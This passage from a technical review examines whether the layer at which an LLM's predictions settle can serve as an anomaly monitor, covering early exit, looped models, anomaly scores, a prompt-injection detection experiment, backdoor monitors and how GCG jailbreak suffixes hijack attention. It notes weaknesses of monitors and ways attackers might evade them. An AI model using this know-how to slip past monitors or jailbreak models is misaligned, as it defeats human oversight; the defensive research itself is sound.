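| 6 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.52 | red | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.58 | red | 0 |

Under the last-change rule, the token settles at layer 6, where "red" becomes the top guess and stays there. Under the threshold rule with g = 0.5, it settles at layer 2, where the top guess is still "mat", which ends up with a probability of 2%. Lowering g to 0.1 moves settling to layer 4, still before "red" becomes the top guess. The last-change rule is sensitive to tiny shifts in probability when the top words are nearly tied, because these shifts can change the top guess, but the threshold rule ignores them.

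The last-change rule can also count a token as settled before the threshold rule does. Suppose the right word ranks first from layer 0 onward, but its probability at layer 0 is only 5%, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other words. If the model ends up 99% sure of that word, the distance at layer 0 is above 0.8, so the threshold rule treats the token as far from settled at a layer where the last-change rule already counts it as settled.

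Whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers, settles early or late also depends partly on how settling is defined. Using the last-change rule and the logit lens, Hu found that 85% of its tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers, the highest share among six models. The lowest was 33%, in Llama-3.1-8B. But in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's scores over the whole vocabulary with the final scores and found that the two were already similar in GPT-OSS-20B's early layers. The top candidates kept changing places because their probabilities were so close.

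### Early exit

Engineers have long measured settling for a different reason, which is to save computation. With early exit, the model stops at an intermediate layer once a rule judges the prediction good enough. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) traces the method for text generation to a 2020 framework by Elbayad and colleagues that varies the number of layers from token to token. In 2022, Schuster and colleagues added confidence thresholds and a way to calibrate them, in a system called CALM. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, reviews the usual rules:

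| Rule | The model stops when |
|---|---|
| Confidence | the top guess is probable enough |
| Saturation | the vector barely changes between layers |
| Trained classifier | a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe |
| Patience | several layers in a row give the same answer |
| Convergence | the KL divergence between successive predictions is tiny |
| Halting probability | the learned chances of stopping add up to a set total |

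Early exit is harder than monitoring because an exit rule must predict at layer l that nothing important will change in later layers, whereas a monitor can analyze all the layers after the model finishes. In the invented example, a confidence rule with a threshold of 0.85 would stop at layer 0 and output the wrong word, "mat". A patience rule that waits for three matching layers would stop at layer 2 and output the same word.

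Real models make such early guesses too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to decode Pythia-6.9B as it continued Wikipedia passages. The ten most frequent tokens in English made up over 75% of the model's top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of its final predictions. Later layers overturned almost 80% of those early guesses. The model has so little context at that depth that a common word is its best guess.

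Early exit seems to save little in current models. Wei and colleagues gave the exit rule an unfair advantage by letting it compare each layer's scores with the final ones before deciding. They then looked for the cut-off that skipped the most layers while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school maths (GSM8K) |
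|---|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

They call these figures upper bounds, which is too strong, because a rule based on each token's actual settling layer could do better than theirs, which uses one similarity cut-off for every token. Hu estimates that in the five models without mixture-of-experts layers, the layers above the average settling layer hold 7–24% of the parameters. Still, in both studies, most models need most of their layers for a typical token.

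Training seems to be part of the cause. Wei and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-12B and found that the middle layers became less like the final layer as pretraining went on. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning made the scores approach their final values later. However, larger models in the same family usually had more redundant layers.

If ordinary tokens already settle in the top quarter of the layers, an attack can't make them settle much later, which limits what a timing monitor can detect. An attack could still make tokens settle unusually early, or change the share that settle late. Wei and colleagues also found that the similarity between each layer's vector and the final one varied little from input to input. That makes a baseline easy to establish, but it suggests that similarity curves may contain little information about any particular prompt.

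### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (February 2026) defines a deep-thinking token as one whose predicted distribution first comes within g = 0.5 of its final distribution in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, these are layers 30 to 35. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

The experiment used eight model variants and four sets of hard maths and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. For each variant and question set, the researchers sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations and averaged 0.687, compared with an average of −0.594 for the number of tokens.

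Each of these correlations comes from only five points, which makes high values easy to get. Length correlated negatively, so preferring shorter responses would score +0.594. Self-certainty, which measures confidence from the final layer alone, averaged 0.605. The advantage of using the intermediate layers was therefore fairly small.

Late settling goes with right answers, which may seem odd if hard questions also settle late. The likely reason is that the ratio depends on the kind of text the model writes. Connecting words and stock phrases tend to settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late. A long response that goes off track contains more filler, which lowers its ratio. In one published pair of answers to the same geometry problem, the wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%.

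The reasoning setting has a similar effect. At higher settings, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate but had a lower ratio, probably because it spread its work over more tokens. A monitor with a single baseline could therefore wrongly flag a change of setting as a change in behaviour.

The choice of distance matters even more. With the same models and the same 2025 questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation for one variant from 0.869 to −0.698. According to the paper, this happened because KL divergence is numerically unstable when early layers spread their probability over many tokens.

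The most useful result for monitoring came from measuring only the first 50 tokens of each response. The researchers drew 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios over those tokens, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting reached 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. If 50 tokens are enough to rank responses by quality, a monitor might not have to wait for a complete reply. But this test compared responses to the same question, whereas a monitor has to compare responses to different users' questions.

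### What moves the settling layer in harmless text

The timing depends heavily on the kind of word being predicted. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which the model's eventual choice first became its top guess. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at around layer 5 for words such as "the" and near layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The timing also depends on a token's position within an answer. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a three-token fact such as "New York City", the first token became the top guess at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, because the later tokens are easy to predict once the model has produced "New". Both patterns also held for the layer at which a token last became the top guess.

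A jump of 15 layers can therefore occur just because the next word is a noun. A monitor that averages the layer at which predictions settle over a whole reply would partly measure how many nouns the reply contains, so it must compare each word with the same kind of word at the same point in an answer.

Difficulty also delays settling, and the best evidence is still the link between a question's settling layer and how long Pythia took to learn it. Belrose and colleagues dated the learning by running 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B on multiple-choice questions and noting when each answer stopped changing. The correlations depend on the task and the lens:

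| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---:|---:|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.517 | 0.537 |
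| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE (the same, with fewer examples) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The two lenses sometimes rank the same questions in very different orders, most clearly on QQP. Someone using the logit lens could conclude that predictions for difficult pairs settle early.

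Late settling may partly reflect indecision rather than difficulty. Pythia got only 21.4% of the LogiQA questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet the correlation was about 0.5. Both measures record when an answer becomes stable, whether or not it is right, so a question whose options the model assigns similar probabilities would settle late on both. A monitor could measure that indecision more simply from the final probabilities.

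The position of the useful information in the prompt also affects when the prediction settles. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model several documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The right answer first became the top guess at about the same depth wherever the document was. But when the document was in the middle of a long prompt, the model took many more layers to settle on that answer. This is a problem for monitoring of assistants that read long files, because the settling depth can vary among harmless files depending on where the relevant passage falls.

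The language of the prompt can have the same effect. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama3-8B as it processed the German for "one two three four five six seven". The intermediate layers mostly produced English tokens, and the correct German tokens appeared only in the later layers. Under the last-change rule, a switch from "eight" to "acht" counts as a change in the prediction, even though the meaning is the same. A monitor calibrated on English could therefore flag prompts just because they are in German.

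### Models that repeat a block of layers

Looped language models run the same block of layers several times before predicting each token, so the number of loops is an explicit measure of depth. Some of them learn when to stop. In Ouro, a family of looped models trained with four loops, a small gate looks at the vector after loop t and outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

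pₜ = λₜ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. As *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes, the model can stop at the first loop where p₁ + … + pₜ reaches a threshold. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after the second loop and 0.8 after the third.

Left to itself, the gate would learn always to use the last loop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, explains that loops with more probability get more training, which improves them and attracts still more probability. The training objective therefore includes a reward for spreading the probability out:

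loss = Σₜ pₜ × (prediction loss at loop t) − β × H(p)

where β sets the size of the reward.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, applied the last-change rule to eight looped models. They needed no special lens, because every loop ends at the point where the model normally applies the output matrix. In six of the models, 76–89% of the generated tokens settled at the first loop. Only Huginn settled gradually, with 33% of its tokens settled after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops for 90% to settle. Ouro's gate was a poor measure of settling, because in runs of six loops it stopped 3.2–4.1 loops after the answer had settled.

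Harder questions barely changed any of this. The number of changes in the top guess differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of competition maths problems. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) likewise found that Ouro's exits cluster at the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and that neighbouring tokens mostly exit at similar depths. The paper attributes this to the reward for spreading probability, which applies to every token separately, however easy the token is.

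Other results show a clearer link with difficulty. *SanSi* (2026) tested a looped model on puzzles that require a known number of steps, such as following a chain of people who call each other liars. The average settling loop rose from 1.0 for one step to 2.3 for eight steps and 4.2 for sixteen. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that letting each token stop at its own depth gave better accuracy on school maths than a fixed depth with the same average number of loops, in both Ouro and Huginn.

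The type of task probably explains much of the difference. In a written solution to a maths problem, most tokens are easy to predict even if the problem is hard, so an average over all tokens hides the few hard ones. In the liar puzzles, the model has to do all the steps silently before giving a single answer. This suggests that a monitor should look at the tokens where the model commits to an answer or decides whether to comply, rather than average over the whole reply.

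Pagadala's own experiment, on 8,517 test questions with Ouro-1.4B, shows that the way thresholds are chosen can reverse a comparison between timing signals. It compared how many loops a trained probe and Ouro's gate could save while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. The probe saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loops than the gate when thresholds had to meet this limit with a margin for sampling error, but 2.2 points less without the margin. The probe also showed no clear advantage over a convergence rule that needs no training and measures the KL divergence between successive loops' answers.

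## Turning the measurements into an anomaly score

A settling layer of 27 is a warning only if harmless prompts of the same kind rarely settle there. A monitor therefore needs a record of normal timing and a rule for how large a deviation should raise an alarm.

### From harmless traffic to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect reference traffic, meaning prompts that the operator has good reason to think are harmless.
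2. Run the model on them and record the timing, such as the settling layer at the final token and the arrival layer for each block of text.
3. Group the records by format, length and difficulty.
4. Fit a model of normal values in each group. This can be as simple as a mean and a standard deviation.
5. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, and set the threshold at the score that this share of harmless prompts exceeds.

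The reference traffic has to resemble the traffic the monitor will be used on. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions was a poor reference for an email assistant or a model answering questions about code, so they calibrated their monitor separately for each. The reference set also needs harmless prompts that look harmful. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, harmful prompts were easier to separate from routine requests than from harmless prompts near the safety boundary. One prompt in the harmless set was "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials." Fitting and testing a monitor only on routine requests would overstate how well it works.

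The model must also behave normally while the operator collects the data. Min and colleagues trained backdoored copies of Llama-3-8B, and one of them misbehaved even without its trigger. Its clean and triggered inputs then produced similar scores, and the monitor missed 77% of the attacks.

Grouping matters because format affects when information arrives, while difficulty and the position of the relevant passage affect when the prediction settles. Length can also affect internal measurements. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) measured how widely a model's internal vectors spread across different directions. Padding honest prompts with filler raised the average spread from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the average for lies.

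Difficulty is the hardest of the three to group by, because nobody labels live prompts with it. An operator could estimate it from the topic or from a smaller model's confidence. Estimating it from the monitored model's settling layer would be circular, since every prompt that settled late would count as hard and none would look unusually late. An attacker could also exploit the grouping by wrapping a harmful request in a maths problem, so that the monitor compares it with prompts that normally settle late.

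The last step needs more data than one might expect. Min and colleagues used 200 clean examples for most of their tests. They set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless inputs, scoring each example against a model fitted on the other 199, but the monitor flagged 12–22% of new harmless inputs, depending on the test. They attribute this to the small sample, but chance alone should move the rate by only about two percentage points in either direction, and every reported rate was above 10%. Part of the cause may be that they refitted only the final stage of the calculation when they left out an example, so that example had still helped define what was normal at each layer.

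With 200 harmless examples, even a threshold set at their highest score would flag about one new harmless prompt in 200. An operator who wants a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 10,000 examples in each group, unless they trust a fitted curve to describe the rare cases. Five formats, four length bands and three levels of difficulty make 60 groups, which require at least 600,000 examples in total.

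### A worked example

The simplest anomaly score is the number of standard deviations between a measurement x and the group's mean μ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where σ is the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a prompt settles at layer 27 in a model with 32 layers. With invented figures for normal traffic, its score depends on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Mean settling layer | Standard deviation | Score |
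|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All traffic | 20 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Other hard maths prompts | 26 | 2 | 0.5 |

If settling layers roughly follow a bell curve, about 1% of all traffic settles this late, compared with about 31% of hard maths prompts. A monitor that flags the latest-settling 1% of all traffic would therefore flag nearly a third of hard maths prompts, including this one.

Grouping can also reveal anomalies that a comparison with all traffic would miss. Suppose another prompt looks like a hard maths problem but settles at layer 20. It scores 0 against all traffic and −3 against hard maths, where only about one prompt in 740 would settle that early. Perhaps the maths is a disguise and the model is doing something much easier.

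Late settling is difficult to detect in the hard maths group. The last layer, 31, is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so no prompt in the group can score higher than that, and a threshold of 3 would never flag a prompt that settles late.

### Scoring several measurements at once

With more than one measurement, a monitor also has to judge combinations. Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to do this:

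D = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

x is the list of measurements for one prompt, μ is the list of each measurement's mean, and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much each measurement varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. With a single measurement, D is the absolute value of the z-score.

Suppose the arrival layer has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2, the settling layer has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is 0.8. A prompt that arrives at layer 17 and settles at layer 23 is one standard deviation late on both, and its D is about 1.1. A prompt that arrives and settles at layer 17 is also one standard deviation from each mean, but its D is about 3.2. Late arrival normally goes with late settling, so this combination is unusual, which two separate z-scores would not show.

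Min and colleagues apply the same idea to the size of the change at each layer. If δₗ is what layer l adds to the final token's vector, they compute

sₗ = ‖ (δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ ‖

where μₗ and σₗ hold the normal mean and standard deviation of every entry in the vector. They convert each sₗ to a z-score and combine the layers into one Mahalanobis distance. Since 200 examples are too few to estimate reliably how 28 to 48 layers vary together, they use a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

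An isolation forest picks a measurement at random, cuts its range at a random value, and repeats this until each example is alone. It does this many times, and examples that need fewer cuts on average get higher anomaly scores. If six prompts settle at layers 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 31, the first cut has a 9 in 13 chance of landing between 22 and 31, which isolates the prompt at layer 31. The prompt at layer 20 always needs at least two cuts, one on each side.

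*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* uses an isolation forest fitted only on harmless prompts. The forest's inputs are ranks that describe how close a prompt is, at each layer, to harmless examples in a fixed reference bank. The bank also contains known malicious requests, so the method requires some examples of harmful content, though not jailbreaks.

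Local outlier factor compares how densely examples are packed around a given example with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means the example is unusually isolated. If nearly all casual questions settle within one layer of each other, a prompt that settles three layers away stands out, but the same gap would be unremarkable among maths prompts spread over ten layers. The method therefore does some of the grouping automatically, but only when the measurements are enough to tell which group a prompt belongs to.

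### The prompt-injection experiment of 2023

Belrose and colleagues used the last two methods in their prompt-injection test. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a line telling it to print a randomly chosen wrong answer. At every layer, they used the tuned lens to decode the log probability of each answer option, or the difference between the two log probabilities if the task had only two options. They joined these numbers into one list per prompt, so a question with four options has about 144 numbers over the model's 36 layers.

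They fitted an isolation forest and a local outlier factor detector on normal prompts only, using the software's default settings, and tested them on a separate mixture of normal and injected prompts. The baseline was a modified Mahalanobis distance computed from the middle layer's full vector. These are the AUROCs, pooled over ten random splits of the data, with the effect of the attack on the model's accuracy:

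| Task | Trajectory, isolation forest | Trajectory, local outlier factor | Middle layer only | Accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
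| QQP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

(F1 is an accuracy measure that balances missed answers against wrongly chosen ones.)

The trajectory and the single layer both reached 1.00 on five of the tasks, so those tasks can't show which approach is better. The trajectory scored higher than the single layer only on ARC-Challenge.

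The choice of lens mattered a lot on some tasks. Switching from the tuned lens to the logit lens lowered the local outlier factor's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.61 on BoolQ and to 0.68 on QNLI. But on SciQ, the logit lens did better than the tuned lens with both detectors.

These results don't isolate timing, because the detectors also received the final answer probabilities. An injected line could leave the settling layer at 25 but raise the final probability from 60% to 99.9%, which would make the last few numbers in the list abnormal.

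The detectors also don't use the order of the layers. Isolation forests and local outlier factor treat each number as a separate column. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would not have changed Belrose and colleagues' AUROCs, apart from the randomness of the forest. A shift in depth can still raise the score, because it changes the values at particular layers, but so can any other change in those values.

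Detection was mostly best where the attack succeeded, so the detectors may often be responding to the changed answer itself, which a monitor could read from the last layer.

Two tasks don't fit that pattern. On MC TACO the attack greatly reduced accuracy, but neither trajectory detector scored above 0.74. On SST-2 about half the answers were still right, yet detection was perfect. The added line alone may have triggered the SST-2 detector, since every injected prompt contained nearly the same sentence and no normal prompt did. The experiment didn't include prompts with a harmless extra line, so it can't rule this out.

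### A control that would isolate timing

A fairer test would add a harmless line of the same length and style as the injection to the normal prompts, such as "Ignore any spelling mistakes and just print the answer". It would also pair each injected prompt with a harmless one of similar difficulty that the model answers the same way, with about the same final probability. Then neither the wording nor the final output would reveal the attack.

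Researchers could compare three detectors on those pairs: one that receives only the final probabilities, one that receives only the arrival and settling layers, and one that receives both. If the matching works, the probability detector should score close to 0.5. If the timing detector also scores close to 0.5, timing carries no signal of its own. If it scores well above 0.5, attacks affect timing in a way that can't be detected from the final probabilities.

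The test should include attacks that failed. A timing signal that also appears when the model resists would reveal the attempted attack, which an operator might want to know about even if the reply is safe. However, matching excludes the most extreme successful attacks, because few harmless prompts will produce a wrong answer with 99.9% certainty.

### Published scores that come close

No published detector appears to use the settling layer itself as its anomaly score. The same seems true of the arrival layer, though this is less certain because the idea has no standard name. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* computes its deep-thinking ratio directly from settling layers, but uses it to measure reasoning effort, not to flag abnormal inputs.

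Nyoma's measure of cross-layer instability is probably the closest to a timing-based anomaly score. It uses the logit lens to count how many different top guesses appear in the upper layers. In GPT-2 small, it separated trained lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92, and from the same wrong answers given by a model that had never learned the right ones with an AUROC of 0.97. But the count doesn't record depth, so guesses that change at layers 7 and 8 score the same as guesses that change at layers 9 and 11. The results also come from a 12-layer model and a small set of simple facts.

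*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the idea of abnormal timing. It aims to detect maths problems that a model has memorised from its training data, and reports that models tend to commit to an answer earlier on these problems. The method records the probability of every digit at each layer, how concentrated those probabilities are, and how both have changed from the layer below. A small neural network trained on labelled examples then separated memorised from new problems, with AUROCs of 0.905 to 0.982 in four models.

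Those scores mix timing with content, since the classifier's input includes which digits the model favours. The memorised problems also came from older collections than the new ones, so the two sets may differ in other ways. A second experiment by He, Zhao and colleagues avoids this mismatch. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the model on problems that the model had mostly not memorised. The share that the classifier flagged rose from 2.2% before training to 45.1% in the version with the most trainable parameters. Since the problems were the same each time, the change must have come from the model. But that version could reproduce 78.5% of the problems word for word, so the classifier still missed many that the model had memorised.

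Some evidence also suggests that timing may not be the best signal. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals for detecting backdoors in Llama-3-8B, including a token's logit-lens rank and the KL divergence. The size of the change between layers best separated triggered inputs from clean ones. A settling layer was not among the signals they named, but it depends on the same kind of decoded predictions as the logit-lens rank.

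### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Timing scores are a form of mechanistic anomaly detection. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) describes the aim of this approach as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons", without requiring people to understand those reasons.

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. The model might predict that the cameras will show the diamond because it will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, so a detector has to use the model's internal computation to tell them apart.

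EleutherAI developed detectors based on attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much changing each part of a model would affect its output. According to its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, these did not consistently beat simpler detectors that use only the activations. Scoring a batch of inputs together worked better than scoring them one at a time. Batch scoring could help an operator review a day's logs, but not decide whether to block a single reply.

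Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reported the fullest set of results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". They fitted detectors on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Alice and Bob questions.

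Their first version used only the names Alice and Bob, and they suspected that detectors were just picking up the name. When they used 16 names for each character and tested on names not in the fitting data, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. The prompt-injection experiment has the same weakness because of its repeated line.

The results varied widely between tasks and models. These are four of the ten tasks, with the average AUROC across detectors and the best single result:

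| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Llama had learned the faulty rule on both the population and sentiment tasks, so there was an anomaly to find. The best results overstate how well detection would work in practice, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which detector to pick.

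Switching to a different outlier method made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on the same activations had a correlation of 0.97. Detection depended much more on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. A better outlier method would therefore probably not make a timing monitor work if attacks and harmless prompts have similar timing.

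In the study's SciQ task, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector fitted with the easy set as its baseline could treat an ordinary "false" as an anomaly. Mistral's average AUROC on this task was only 0.524.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging. The results suggested that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these detectors would not reliably catch, and the team decided to give the work lower priority.

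The monitor by Min and colleagues, published in April 2026, also fits the definition and did much better on backdoors. On average, it missed 0.9% of triggered inputs in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% in Gemma-2-9B, 9.4% in Llama-3-8B and 6.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. The last two averages fall to 4.2% and 1.3% after excluding one copy of each model that misbehaved even without its trigger. These attacks add a trigger to the input, which may make them easier to detect than a faulty rule applied to an ordinary question.

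The same score was almost useless for predicting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58 in three models. In Llama-3-8B, the scores for wrongly answered questions varied more from layer to layer, but their average profile hardly changed. Mahalanobis distance is better suited to detecting a shift away from normal than a wider spread. The spread was not a dependable signal either, since it didn't appear in Gemma-2-9B.

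## Testing the signal on jailbreaks

Most research on what happens inside a model during a jailbreak aims to explain why the attack works, not to detect it. None of the studies in this section compares the settling layers of jailbreaks with those of harmless prompts. The closest evidence is about arrival and comes from work on jailbreak suffixes.

### Suffixes that crowd out the request

A jailbreak suffix is a short string of near-gibberish at the end of a harmful request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies suffixes from a widely used attack called GCG, mostly on Gemma2-2B, a small Google chat model with 26 layers. Each prompt starts with the harmful instruction, followed by the suffix, and ends with the template tokens, which are the fixed chat-format tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

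They used attention knockout to test how the suffix affects the reply. When they blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention between the suffix and other parts of the text made an attack fail only occasionally. They also copied attention's output at the template tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed attempt with the same instruction, and in most cases the failed attempt then succeeded. The suffix therefore seems to work mainly through a few tokens just before the reply, which are the tokens a timing monitor would examine.

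These knockouts blocked every layer at once, so they identify the route but not the arrival layer. To compare layers, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. For a block of text T and a given layer,

D(T) = ⟨c(T), y⟩ / ‖y‖²

where c(T) is everything that attention brings to the final token from T, y is the total that attention brings from all positions, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the contributions of two blocks are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the total is (4, 2), and their scores are 14/20 = 0.7 and 6/20 = 0.3. The scores of all blocks add up to 1. A block that pulls against the total gets a negative score, which allows another block to score above 1.

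The researchers plotted the scores for one harmful instruction with two different suffixes. The first suffix, a row of exclamation marks, failed as an attack. With the second, a successful GCG suffix, the instruction's contribution faded after layer 7 and the suffix dominated after layer 15. On this prompt, a monitor of arrival layers would have detected that the request stopped contributing unusually early and that a different block of the prompt dominated the upper layers.

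That comparison used only one pair of prompts. For a larger one, they attached six types of suffix to 30 harmful instructions: GCG suffixes, random characters or words, irrelevant facts, formatting requests, forceful but harmless demands (such as starting with a French greeting), and handwritten jailbreaks. The dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other types. However, this figure is an average over the upper half of the layers, so it measures how much the suffix contributes there, not the layer at which it takes over.

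This is the best-controlled result on jailbreaks so far. Length can't explain it, because all the suffixes had roughly 20 tokens. The random words make strangeness alone an unlikely explanation, and the French greeting makes a forceful tone an unlikely one. GCG suffixes also stood out when the instruction was harmless, so the score appears to depend on the suffix rather than the topic of the request. Flagging these harmless requests would be acceptable in a monitor, since few users end messages with this kind of gibberish. But handwritten jailbreaks scored much lower than GCG suffixes, so a threshold set for GCG might miss them.

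The suffixes that worked on the most requests tended to have the highest dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, but there was no such relationship in the first and last layers. The pattern also held for attempts the model refused. A monitor that read the right layers might therefore detect the most dangerous suffixes most easily, even when the attack fails.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test a detector, so they report no AUROC or false-positive rate for ordinary traffic. They also knew where each suffix began, which a monitor would not. A monitor could use the highest score of any 20-token block, but this might flag a harmless prompt in which a short question follows a long pasted document, because the question should dominate there too. The score is only a share of one layer's attention output, so a suffix could supply 90% of that output in a layer where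 attention adds very little.

For this attack, detection may not even be necessary. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, selected the 1% with the highest attention weights and reduced them to a tenth of their size. This doesn't require knowing whether a prompt contains a suffix:

| Model | Attack success, before → after | General knowledge (MMLU), before → after |
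|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The test prompts were chosen so that about 60% of the attacks would succeed at first. The defence uses the size of the contributions but not their timing.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a similar loss of attention to the harmful request in four larger models. They measured the final token's attention to the request within a jailbreak and divided it by the final token's attention to the same request sent alone. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across layers and heads was about 0.8 with an ineffective 60-token suffix and 0.3 with an optimised suffix of the same length.

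The ratio also fell in two attacks that don't use suffixes, one that surrounds the request with fluent text and one that puts many example exchanges before it. To keep the length fixed, Hu and colleagues replaced random parts of the added text with the letter "x" and measured how attention changed as they restored it. But almost any meaningful text would probably draw more attention than a row of x's, so a harmless passage of the same length would have been a better comparison. Their main comparisons also pool all the layers. Heatmaps of a GCG attack on Gemma2-9B show how far attention to the request fell in each layer and head, but not the layer at which the request's information reaches the final token.

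The request still plays some part in the model's computation during a jailbreak. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) finds that the most important components in jailbreaks attend to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at the same time. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also describes targeted changes in attention rather than a general disruption. A monitor that only checked whether the request was absent from the computation would probably miss many attacks.

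### Uncertainty across the prompt

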